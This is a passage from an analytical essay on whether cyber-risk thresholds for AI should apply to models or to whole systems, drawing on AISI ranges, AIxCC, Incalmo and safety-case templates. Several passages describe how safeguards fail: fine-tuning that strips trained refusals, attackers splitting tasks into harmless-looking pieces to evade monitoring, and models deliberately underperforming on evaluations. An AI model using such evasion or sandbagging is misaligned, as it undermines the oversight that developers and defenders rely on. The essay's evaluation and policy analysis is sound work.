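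Even a perfectly controlled version of this comparison couldn't distinguish substitution from complementarity, because AISI changed the model, and a better model should do better in the same scaffold under either hypothesis. Testing for substitution would require putting Sol in a more elaborate scaffold and seeing whether it could then do what Astra does without one. Astra would also have to be tested in a more elaborate scaffold to find evidence of complementarity, on a range it can't already beat every time.

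One observation from Zero Energy does suggest that better models can substitute for some scaffolding. AISI saw the Astra models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges. A model that writes its own tools creates part of its scaffold during the attack, so engineers have less to add beforehand. The model still needs somewhere to run those tools and enough tokens to develop them.

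AISI regards growing cyber ability as a by-product of general improvements in areas like autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, better models will probably stop needing scaffolding that keeps them on course before they stop needing specialist tools such as fuzzers. A fuzzer runs a program millions of times, which a model can't do through reasoning alone, however good its judgement.

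### Newer models get more from a larger budget

The computing budget is also part of a system, and there is evidence about it across model generations. AISI measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, in human working time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it later reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded that trend.

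Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes a July analysis in which AISI found the trend about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If task length doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one. After a year, tasks would be about 6 times as long with the smaller budget and 17 times as long with the larger. The larger budget's advantage would have nearly tripled, so token budget and model improvement would be complements.

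An evaluator who tests every model with the same small token budget will therefore underestimate newer models by more than older ones. Attackers can use a larger budget without any extra engineering, and it needn't cost much. An outside estimate put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Mythos Preview at $12,500, but Crosley points out that this priced every token at the higher rate for output. AISI later put the cost of a run of that length with a Claude Opus 4 model at about $85.

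On Zero Energy, by contrast, the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with the better model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The two findings are compatible because both models could already solve Zero Energy, so a larger budget would not have helped. Larger budgets matter most on tasks that a model can only sometimes finish.

### Booz Allen's unit of risk

*The Offensive Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the US consulting firm and government contractor Booz Allen, argues that "the real unit of cyber risk" is increasingly the model, harness, tools and autonomy together, and that testing models in isolation understates the danger.

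The report's Cyber Weapon Index averages two scores. One measures how well a model finds planted and unknown flaws in compiled programs, and the other measures how far it gets through an attack on a realistic company network, with and without login credentials. Booz Allen relied on the network's records instead of the models' own accounts. Of 18 American and Chinese models, 17 got into the network, but only Claude Mythos completed the whole attack. It scored 74 and 86, for an index of 80. Booz Allen later tested newer models and revised the rankings.

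These results are better evidence about models than about harnesses. The index ranks 18 models, and the large differences between them are a reason to keep considering which model a system contains. Booz Allen would need to compare the same model in different harnesses to support the claim that harnesses "dramatically amplify" capability. The firm also has a commercial interest, since it sells cyber services and urges the US government to speed up its use of AI for attack and defense.

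Even if the system is the right unit of risk, that doesn't settle whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. A system attacks the network under either hypothesis, but if better models substitute for scaffolding, the model would account for a growing share of what the system can do.

### Ten models in the same scaffolds

Singer and colleagues came closer to the necessary comparison by running ten models, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in several versions of Incalmo. In the full version, each model succeeded in 6 to 9 of ten networks. Without the services that tracked the network and possible routes through it, models succeeded in 1 to 5 fewer networks. Without the broad tasks, no model succeeded in any network.

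The number of networks with a success therefore varied by at most three between models, but fell to zero without the broad tasks. Small models using Incalmo also outperformed larger models using the plain scaffold on nine of the ten networks. In 2025, adopting this scaffold would have helped more than switching to a better model.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether the scaffold's value changes as models improve. Every model scored zero without the broad tasks, so the gain from adding them equals the final score and is necessarily largest for the models that scored highest. The experiment also lacked the strongest OpenAI models of the time, because their safeguards stopped them from carrying out the attacks.

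Not every scaffold designed for hacking helps this much, so the choice of scaffold can determine whether a model appears capable. Singer and colleagues also tested CAI, the open-source scaffold that Alias Robotics credits for much of its progress, and it failed to reach a valuable target in any of the ten networks.

In Team Atlanta's later patching test, by contrast, the choice among similar coding agents mattered little, and the models could already repair more than half of the flaws. Together with the Incalmo results, this suggests that a scaffold matters most when it does something the model can't yet do alone.

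### The argument over Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, through a program called Project Glasswing. It wanted them to fix flaws before models with similar abilities became widely available. The announcement started an argument over how much of the achievement was due to the model.

AISLE, a startup that sells AI for finding security flaws, gave small open-weight models the relevant code for some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes AISLE as reporting that all eight models detected the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Fort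 argued from these results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that a company's lasting advantage lies in "the system, not the model".

Critics objected that AISLE had already done the hardest part. Mythos Preview had to search large programs, whereas the small models received the few lines that mattered. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the debate, the small models also received hints, including a description of the kind of flaw to look for.

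The small models also raised false alarms. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion noted that they flagged flawed code 18 times out of 18 but also flagged sound code 12 times out of 18. If one function in a thousand contains a flaw, those rates would produce about 666 false alarms for every real flaw found. AISLE's sample was small, so the true false-alarm rate could be quite different, but even a much lower rate would produce far more false alarms than real finds.

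A good system could choose the code, supply the context and remove the false alarms, which is presumably what Fort means by the system's advantage. But AISLE supplied the code and context by hand in its experiment, so it didn't show that a system could do this automatically. A critic commenting on the essay cited a test by the security company Semgrep in which even frontier models failed to find the flaws without hints. The critic also said that in AISLE's own follow-up, small models found the FreeBSD flaw but not the more complicated one in OpenBSD.

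Fort has since offered results from AISLE's complete system. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he cites a ranking from the University of California, Berkeley, that puts AISLE first in three of eight categories of flaw discovery, ahead of Google and Anthropic. This is better evidence that the system works on real software, but it comes from the company's founder, and the ranking doesn't adjust for how much each organization spent or which models it used.

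Airbus Protect (2026), another security vendor, argues that nobody can separate the model's contribution from expert guidance without an independent audit of the scaffolds and prompts behind Anthropic's showcased discoveries. This criticism is fair for those discoveries, but it applies less to AISI's tests, because AISI, an outside organization, ran the model itself.

### Better at exploiting than at finding

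Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

Epoch AI also explains why earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic released a stronger version to its partners, with the same name but different weights.

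The index still measures models inside systems. It combines tests that allow one attempt with others that count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds, and the scores come from several organizations that use their own scaffolds. A 7-month lead is too large to dismiss on those grounds, especially as Mythos Preview also did well in AISI's ranges, but better setups could explain some of it.

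Epoch AI could not tell how large the improvement was in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

The library curl, which AIxCC also used, is a useful test because its developers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools. Older models in good systems had apparently left little for it to find, at least in a program that had been examined unusually well.

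Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms, partly because it can check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. In earlier systems, conventional software or a separate agent did much of this checking. A model that can do it reliably is another example of substitution, because it replaces part of the system. The system still has to search millions of lines of code, and the budget for that search still matters a great deal.

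AISLE's results, if they hold up, would show that a weak model in a good system can match a strong model in a plainer one, but not what the strong model could do in AISLE's system. The Gondar experiment only partly supports the claim that the system matters more than the model. The weaker model with the better scaffold beat the stronger model without it, but the stronger model gained even more from the same scaffold.

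### Models just behind the frontier

Scaffolds also help only when the model has some minimum ability. Singer and colleagues got meaningful results only from closed models. The open-weight models they tried, including versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek, couldn't follow instructions or run commands correctly, so better tools helped them little. By 2026 open-weight models were capable enough, as GLM-5's strong result in Gondar showed.

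On 70 cyber tasks that AISI ran for its July 2026 comparison, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from four to five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The two open-weight models were further behind on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

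Incalmo helped weaker models most on long attacks, so testing these models on a range without a scaffold like Incalmo may understate their abilities more than testing them on short tasks would. If so, scaffolding could matter less for the newest frontier model and more for the open-weight models a few months behind it. Those models are more likely to fall below a threshold when their developers test them, and once the weights are public, no company can withdraw them if someone later builds a scaffold that pushes the models over the threshold.

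## Whether testing a model can reveal what later systems will do

Step 3 is the claim that testing a model doesn't capture what people can build around it. Someone who wants to keep thresholds on models can reasonably reply that a model's rating can describe the most that any relevant attacker could do with the model, instead of how it did in one particular scaffold.

### The best result any scaffold could give

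Write S(B) for all the scaffolds, including their conventional tools, that an attacker could get hold of and run with a budget of B. The rating of model m is then

R(m, B) = the largest value of C(m, s) for any s in S(B).

The rating R is the highest score that any system built around the model by an attacker with budget B could reach, so it already accounts for scaffolds. OpenAI comes close to this definition with its rule that evaluators should approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of the model, but it doesn't specify a budget.

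In the Gondar experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 16 of 54 Java flaws when run with the simple scaffold and 41 when run with Gondar. If attackers can get both scaffolds, the model's rating is at least 41. The average of the two scores would be of little use, since nobody has to use the worse scaffold.

The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts, as long as the attacker can tell which attempt worked. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic counted a cyber puzzle, where success is obvious, as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. For a set of creative biology questions, it preferred the average score because an attacker couldn't check which answers were right. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on those questions, but would have scored 0.81 if Anthropic had taken the best of 30 answers to each. The reasoning is harder to apply to attacks on a live network, where a failed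 attempt may alert the defenders and leave no chance for a second.

Taken literally, the definition would give even a useless model credit for the 8 flaws that the fuzzer Jazzer proved alone, so the rating needs to subtract what conventional tools can do without the model, as OpenAI's "net new" rule does. That leaves 33 flaws for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if Jazzer is the best conventional system.

A scaffold can also contain the answer. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, from 2025, describes a simulated network of a small online shop that neither model could break into, even with hints. Both often succeeded once the evaluators gave them part of the solution code. OpenAI didn't count these successes toward the models' rating, which seems fair, because an attacker who can write that code needs much less help. Incalmo, the toolkit for attacking simulated company networks, is a less clear case, because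 the expert knowledge in it works on many networks. Whoever sets the rating has to decide how much expertise a scaffold can contain before a success no longer counts as the model's.

### Why a low score proves little

Nobody can run every scaffold in S(B), and some of the best ones won't exist until after the test. Evaluators try a few and take the best result, so

C(test) ≤ R(m, B).

A high score can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but a model with a low score may have crossed it too. A high score is good evidence only if the test doesn't overstate the model's ability. A model that can look up published solutions may score above its ability, which is why OpenAI reported only results without internet access when it tested o3 on cyber puzzles. Luck can also inflate the best of several noisy results.

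The AIxCC finalists had far more time to search for good scaffolds than evaluators usually have. They worked for two years, and each team had $2 million for the second year, according to Trail of Bits. After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it settled the rating 25 days later. This comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because the AIxCC teams had to build systems that could patch flaws and run for days without help, which evaluators don't need to do. But once a company releases a model, outsiders can work on scaffolds for as long as the model remains available.

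People knew before AIxCC that such work could improve results. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training, including tools, prompting, scaffolds, extra training data and ways of choosing among several answers. They compared the techniques by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

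These were estimates from published benchmark results, not new experiments. Different techniques helped with different tasks, so a twentyfold gain on one benchmark doesn't guarantee any gain at finding software flaws. Davidson and colleagues also pointed out that such improvements would be hard to govern because many different people and organizations could make them. Evaluators face the same problem, because C(test) comes from one team's search for improvements and can fall short of C(use), the best result anyone achieves.

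### The weak link in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear operators and railways have used them for years. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drew one up for cyber attack, with several of the authors coming from the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Their template is for a developer who wants to argue that a model is harmless because it isn't capable enough, even with its safeguards off. Simplified, the argument runs:

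1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. This is because it can't, for example, help a person without security training find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a junior professional could.
3. We know this because it does badly on test puzzles that call for the same skills.
4. The bad results are real, because the evaluators got the most out of the model that the risk in question requires.

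All the claims above the elicitation claim depend on it. If the evaluators used a poor scaffold, the model's low scores don't support the third claim, and the developer has no reason to believe the first claim.

Goemans and colleagues describe two ways the elicitation claim could be false. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Goemans and colleagues thought the second was very unlikely for 2024 models. OpenAI has since listed deliberate underperformance as a research area in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI suggests either finding a test method that overcomes the problem or using a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability.

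How much effort evaluators need to make depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough for an unskilled attacker. For a sophisticated one, they want evaluators to improve the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning over several rounds, until further work brings little improvement and no known method would predictably bring a large one. They also want the records to be independently reviewed and evaluators to monitor public rankings of AI agents to see what works elsewhere.

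That is a demanding standard, but it covers only *known* methods, so an evaluator could meet it in full and still be wrong about the model a year later. The template deals with later developments at a higher level of its argument, by having the developer watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case when it finds them, and take the model offline in an emergency.

Goemans and colleagues also list two things that would undermine their argument. People who find better scaffolds may not disclose them, and a state may have a private collection of flaws and attacks that evaluators can't use. They suggest setting the capability threshold conservatively to allow for both.

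TrendAI, a security company, says that its system, built mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97% on CyberGym, a public benchmark, more than 12 points ahead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. The company credits its engineering and a private store of knowledge from more than 20 years of research into software flaws. Evaluators testing Opus 4.6 before its release could not have used that store. However, TrendAI is advertising its own product, and if its records cover some of the same flaws as the benchmark, part of the score comes from already having the answers.

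### The models behind the AIxCC systems

AIxCC is a chance to check some of the findings developers published after testing their models, because seven well-funded teams later built systems around those models. In the slides for the awards ceremony, Carney lists the three models that each finalist used most. The rankings are probably by number of requests rather than spending, because Team Atlanta's three are all from OpenAI even though it spent most of its model budget on Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Theori named the same three models to reporters that appear on its slide.

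Nine models appear in the lists. The other four are GPT-4.1, its smaller version GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The five below include every model on Team Atlanta's and Theori's lists:

| Model | Finalists that listed it | Developer's verdict on cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Team Atlanta, FuzzingBrain | Low |
| o3 | Team Atlanta, Theori | Below High |
| o4-mini | Team Atlanta, Theori, Shellphish | Below High |
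| Claude Sonnet 4 | Theori, Trail of Bits, Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug | No formal threshold; no catastrophic capability found |
| Claude Opus 4 | FuzzingBrain, 42-b3yond-6ug | No formal threshold; no catastrophic capability found |

OpenAI rated GPT-4o under the first version of its framework, which still had Low and Medium levels. All of these verdicts were made with care. Given 12 attempts at each professional-level puzzle, o3 solved 59% and o4-mini solved 41%. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, ran its own tests on both models. In those tests, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Irregular concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. The two Claude models each solved 22 of 39 puzzles from a public benchmark.

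A few months later, by Zhang and colleagues' count, systems built on these models and similar ones found 54 of the 63 planted flaws in AIxCC and 25 that nobody had known about. The developers may have missed something.

OpenAI arguably had a High model before it treated any model as High. A model can qualify by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", and the AIxCC systems had clearly automated the discovery part, in software that people really use. OpenAI's cyber tests for o3 consisted of puzzles and two simulated networks, with a scaffold that gave the model standard hacking tools and a way to run commands. None of these tests resembled a search through hundreds of thousands of lines of unfamiliar source code, so OpenAI hadn't measured this ability. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, which was at least six months late if the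 AIxCC results did qualify.

The word "exploitation" is a problem for this reading, because an AIxCC system only had to make an undefended program crash. TechInformed, reporting on a later OpenAI blog post, describes High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions. AIxCC tested neither ability. Much of the achievement also wasn't new, since fuzzing without a model could find 34 of the planted flaws. Anthropic was looking for catastrophic capability, which is far beyond finding bugs in open-source software.

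The AIxCC results show that the tests behind these ratings left out an important skill, but not that any of the ratings was wrong. The developers were somewhat lucky that their thresholds required more than this skill alone. The ratings might look worse if someone had also given seven teams two years and millions of dollars to make the same models write exploits.

### Claude Sonnet 4 and the test Anthropic skipped

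Incalmo is a harder case to judge. Anthropic had defined its concerns about cyber attack broadly enough to include elite attackers who use a model with an "expert-distilled harness", and Incalmo is about as close to such a harness as any public scaffold. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, but not Claude Sonnet 4, with Incalmo on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, and reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than its predecessor.

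Singer and colleagues tested Sonnet 4 with and without Incalmo. The model succeeded in 37 of 40 networks with Incalmo but only 3 without it, so anyone who saw only the second result would have badly underestimated the model. Anthropic's conclusion probably still holds, because the test networks were easy, but testing without Incalmo would have been just as misleading on harder networks if the gap had been the same.

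Skipping Sonnet 4 was a natural shortcut, because if the larger Opus 4 isn't dangerous in a given scaffold, the smaller model shouldn't be either. OpenAI makes a related assumption in its framework, that a model it distills or fine-tunes from one below the High capability threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have grown significantly.

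Testing a model usually reveals what later systems will do, but models can rank differently inside a system. Team Atlanta found that smaller models such as GPT-4o mini often beat larger ones, and even reasoning models, at its patching tasks. The team guessed that small models were less prone to overthinking simple repairs. This is one team's experience with one kind of task, and defenders do most patching. Still, an evaluator who tests only the flagship model in an elaborate scaffold assumes that the ranking stays the same, and could check this at little expense by also testing a smaller model there.

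### Naming a budget

Defining a model's capability as the best it can do with any scaffold is useful only if the definition states how much the attacker can spend. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used eight hours on one high-end AI chip, costing less than $36, to improve an agent's success on puzzles from a high-school contest by more than 40% relative to where it started. They conclude that risk assessments should allow for the changes an attacker could make within a stated computing budget.

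Stating the budget would make results from different companies easier to compare. A critic who thought OpenAI hadn't tried hard enough could cite the budget instead of arguing over what "best presently-available" means. But the right budget depends on the attacker. A teenager could spend $36, an AIxCC team could spend $135,000 in the final alone, and an intelligence agency could spend many times that.

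A fixed budget also buys more over time. Before Team Atlanta published its system's code in August 2025, an attacker who wanted that system would have had to develop something like it, at great expense. Afterward, the attacker only had to get it working outside the competition and pay to run it, so S(B) grew even though the budget hadn't changed. Evaluators therefore need to report the date of a result along with the budget, and to assume that unskilled attackers can download an expert's scaffold.

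### Borrowing other people's scaffolds

Publication helps evaluators too. By using Incalmo, Anthropic benefited from a research team's work without having to repeat it. With the common platform OSS-CRS, a developer could run each new model in the descendants of the AIxCC systems and count the flaws it finds. Such a test would have filled the gap in the tests of o3.

The results depend heavily on which existing scaffold the evaluators use. Incalmo did so much better than CAI, another public scaffold, that an evaluator using Incalmo and one using CAI could have reached opposite conclusions. Evaluators also cannot use scaffolds that their owners keep secret.

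A scaffold built for an older model may also suit a newer one less well. On one of Anthropic's sets of AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, both below the 0.440 of the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic suspected this was partly because it had tuned the prompts and setup mainly for the older model. If a new model does no better than the last one in a scaffold built for the last one, an evaluator can't assume that the new model is no more capable.

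### Leaving a margin

A safety margin, or buffer, is hard to set because it requires guessing how much future scaffolds will add. Gondar helped one model find 14 more flaws and a larger model in the same family find 25 more, so even the gain from an existing scaffold is a poor guide to what it will do for the next model. A cautious company might use the twentyfold figure from the survey by Davidson and colleagues as its margin. It would then apply safeguards to any model trained with at least a twentieth of the computing power it considered dangerous, including many models that don't need them.

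OpenAI has adopted a margin almost wide enough to include everything. After its models' scores on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a few months, it said it would plan as if each new model could reach High, TechInformed reports. This is prudent when scores rise that fast, and it lets OpenAI start on safeguards before it has a final rating. But because the rise came with a new model, it is evidence of how fast models improve and doesn't show how much room to leave for scaffolds.

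If every new model is inside the margin, the threshold also no longer separates the models that need strong safeguards from those that don't. Part of the resulting burden falls on defenders. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it wants in the long run, and sometimes to interrupt legitimate security work. That disruption may well be worth accepting for a model that can break into a hardened browser, but it is harder to justify for one that might do so if somebody builds the right scaffold.

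### Testing again

If nobody can know on the day of a test how far later systems will exceed the result, the obvious response is to keep testing. In 2026, OpenAI changed Astra's rating from possibly Critical to Critical after "additional evaluations". OpenAI had already tightened security by then, so the wait for a final rating mattered little.

Astra was still unreleased, though, and OpenAI controlled every copy. The change reflected more evidence OpenAI had gathered about a new model, and OpenAI doesn't attribute it to a better scaffold. A stronger example would be a model already on sale whose rating went up because outsiders had found a better way to use it.

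That kind of retest is harder to bring about. The company has to hear about the new scaffold, and the people with the most dangerous ones won't tell it. It also has to be willing to find out that it sold the model too freely. Goemans and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model, and a new test is the first step toward having to. For an open-weight model, a retest can only warn defenders. Goemans and colleagues suggest that the safety case for such a model may need more foresight from the start, which depends on the kind of prediction that a test can't provide.

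## What a threshold on whole systems would require

If step 4 is right that the policies miss dangerous capability, Booz Allen has a good case that the system is the unit of risk. But step 5 proposes a rule, and a rule needs something that people can test and somebody who has to act on the result. Models mostly meet both requirements because, unlike systems, they are fairly few and each has a developer who has the weights before anyone else does.

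### A system can change between two requests

Anyone who rates whole systems has to decide whether changing a setting creates a different system. For example, OpenAI's Daybreak program gives approved security professionals models that refuse fewer of their requests. OpenAI's help page says an approved employee can switch this access on or off in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If she switches it off, the ordinary refusals return with her next request, although the weights, the scaffold and the user haven't changed.

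The computing budget causes the same trouble. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how well GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with extra security training, write exploits for known flaws in V8. Sol did better when each agent was limited to 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600. A model can also change the system. The Astra models built their own tools during AISI's tests, so the system that finished the attack wasn't quite the one AISI had set up.

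A rule can require a new assessment only after a substantial change, as OpenAI's framework already does for its own agents. This works reasonably well when one company makes the changes and measures their effects. But nobody can tell from the size of a change whether it is substantial. The short script that gave GPT-5 its compiler errors quadrupled the model's score on ABAP.

### Thousands of combinations

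Suppose each of the seven AIxCC systems uses a language model for three jobs, and any of the nine models that the finalists used most could do each job. Each system would then have 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible versions, for a total of 5,103 across the seven systems. Sheng and colleagues paid $1,786 to run one system on the 40 C flaws. At that price, running every version once would cost about $9.1 million. Adding a tenth model would create another 1,897 versions.

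A regulator could test only the strongest systems built around each model and assume that the others are no more capable. But it would still be rating models, though with better tests, because the best result that any available system gets from a model is the rating R(m, B) from the previous section.

It could instead rate only the systems that companies sell. There are far fewer of these, and each has an owner who can answer questions. This would cover Theori's Xint and AISLE's product but not an attacker's private system.

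### Nobody in particular crossed the line

The parts of a system may come from developers who have no contact with each other. In the Gondar experiment, the fuzzer Jazzer proved 8 of the 54 Java flaws without a model, and Gondar with the open-weight model GLM-5 proved 35. If the threshold were 30 flaws, Jazzer's developers would not have crossed it. GLM-5's score depends on what others build around it, and a scaffold can't do much without a model, so the first person to cross the threshold would be whoever put the parts together.

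So the natural solution is to apply the rule to that person. The Chinese court in the AlienChat case did something similar when it held the application's developers at fault, not the underlying model. This is a good solution for companies and public bodies, since they can be found and have something to lose. It does little about criminals, because someone willing to break into a hospital's network is unlikely to report that his software has passed 30 out of 54.

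Prosecutors can still punish him afterwards for the break-in, but a threshold is supposed to bring in precautions before the harm.

### Defenders use the same parts

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that defense and attack often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. A system that finds flaws for a maintainer to fix has already done much of an attacker's work. DARPA required the AIxCC finalists to publish their systems so that defenders could use them, and that release can't be reversed. Ordinary institutions are building such systems too. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* discusses how to design scaffolds for the controlled use of frontier models in cyber defense.

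A threshold on systems could exempt most of this work if it covered writing exploits but not finding flaws. The AIxCC systems only had to produce crashes, so they would probably stay below it. I think this is the strongest version of a system threshold, but it doesn't completely separate defenders from attackers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, points out that researchers may try to break into a server to learn what an attacker could do with a flaw. Anyone can also put a model that writes exploits into a published system that previously only found crashes.

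Anyone who builds a scaffold can withhold it, as developers do with model weights. Anthropic plans to offer the flaw-finding tools it developed for Project Glasswing to trusted security teams on request, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to 15 countries*. Restricting one part of a system in this way doesn't require defining the whole system.

### Five places for a safeguard

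Safeguards can work during training, where the developer stores the model's weights, on the developer's servers as they handle customer requests, inside the product that uses the model, or at the target of an attack. A threshold's usefulness depends on where those responsible for it can apply safeguards.

OpenAI gave its models a set of advanced security requests, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, the program's lower tier, which OpenAI says removes the filters that screen requests. So nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training, at least on requests this blunt. But GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further, completed 95.0%. Anyone who has a model's weights can try the same kind of further training, so trained refusals are a reliable safeguard only while the weights are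 secure.

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and every request passes through them, so the developer can check who is asking, watch for abuse and close accounts. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) warn in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that attackers split a job into pieces that look harmless. Scale AI, the testing company they write for, therefore scores whole conversations. But a developer can't score pieces that the attacker sends to another company's model, because it never sees them.

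The important safeguards inside the product are permissions. Codex has a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them, and OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to keep their agents away from sensitive systems and the open internet.

The target's defenses are the only safeguard that doesn't depend on what the attacker is using. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest security model, found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla has since shipped fixes for many of them. A fixed flaw is of no use to an attacker, whether they work by hand, with a fuzzer or with a model. But finding flaws is often faster than fixing them, and users have to install the fixes.

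The table shows what each kind of safeguard can do in four cases:

| Safeguard | Hosted model in its maker's agent | Hosted model in a stranger's scaffold | Open-weight model in an open-source system | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Refusals; staying within limits | Same | Lasts until someone retrains the model | Nothing to train |
| Custody of weights | Maker has them | Maker has them | Ends at release | No weights |
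| Hosted access | Maker sees requests and can cut them off | Same, but maker sees only the model's part | None | None |
| Deployed product | Maker sets permissions | Scaffold's owner sets them | Whoever runs it sets them | Whoever runs it sets them |
| Target's defenses | Available | Available | Available | Available |

### A hosted model, in familiar and unfamiliar hands

When a company puts its own model in its own agent, it can use every safeguard except defending the target, though it may still fail. Oathout and colleagues, drawing on Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure, recount that hackers backed by the Chinese state used the company's coding tool to attack about thirty organizations, with the AI doing perhaps 80% to 90% of the work. But Anthropic was at least in a position to notice the attacks. Whether the threshold applies to the model or the system hardly matters here, because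 the same company controls both.

When someone else builds the scaffold, the model's developer sees only part of what the system does. BugBuster spent $39,800 in the AIxCC final, but only $1,100 of that went on models, so about 97% of its spending was on things the model companies couldn't see. It would have looked like a small customer to them, yet it came second in points for proofs of vulnerability. Cutting off its access might not have achieved much, since its owners could have switched to another company's model or relied on their fuzzers.

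OpenAI relies partly on contracts to control who builds on its models. Daybreak customers may not resell their access or build it into products for outsiders. A separate partner program lets approved security companies, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, put OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI therefore knows who is building on its models, though it may not know everything about what they have built.

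### Open weights, or no model at all

An open-weight model in an open-source system is a hard case for both kinds of threshold. In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models on 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. One open-weight model gave harmful, usable answers to 44% of them, the highest rate of the six. Every closed frontier model did so for under 16%, and two of them for under 1%. The prompts were single questions and an AI judged the answers, so the test measures how willing the models were to help more than how much damage they could do. Scale AI also sells this kind of testing. Still, the gap is large, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

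If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a model threshold can be applied only once, before release. If someone builds a good scaffold a year later, the developer can no longer withhold the weights. A system threshold would take account of the scaffold, but by then it could bind only the people who run the system, and those who would comply aren't the ones who pose the risk. Testing the combined system would still be worthwhile, because defenders could learn what to expect.

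A system with no language model looks like a much better case for system thresholds. A threshold on systems could cover Mayhem, the winner of the Cyber Grand Challenge, but a threshold on models can't, because Mayhem has no model to rate.

It's less clear how anyone would use the result. Plain fuzzing found more than half of the planted AIxCC flaws for about $460, and Google runs it continuously on open-source projects. A threshold low enough to catch such tools would mostly burden the people who use them to fix software. A threshold as high as Critical would not cover them, and would matter only if somebody built a conventional system far better than Mayhem, which came last of fifteen against human teams. That could happen, and a policy that rates only models would not cover it. OpenAI's "net new" rule at least makes clear that tools from before 2021 are outside its policy. Protection against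 those tools has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the target's own defenses.

### Access tiers

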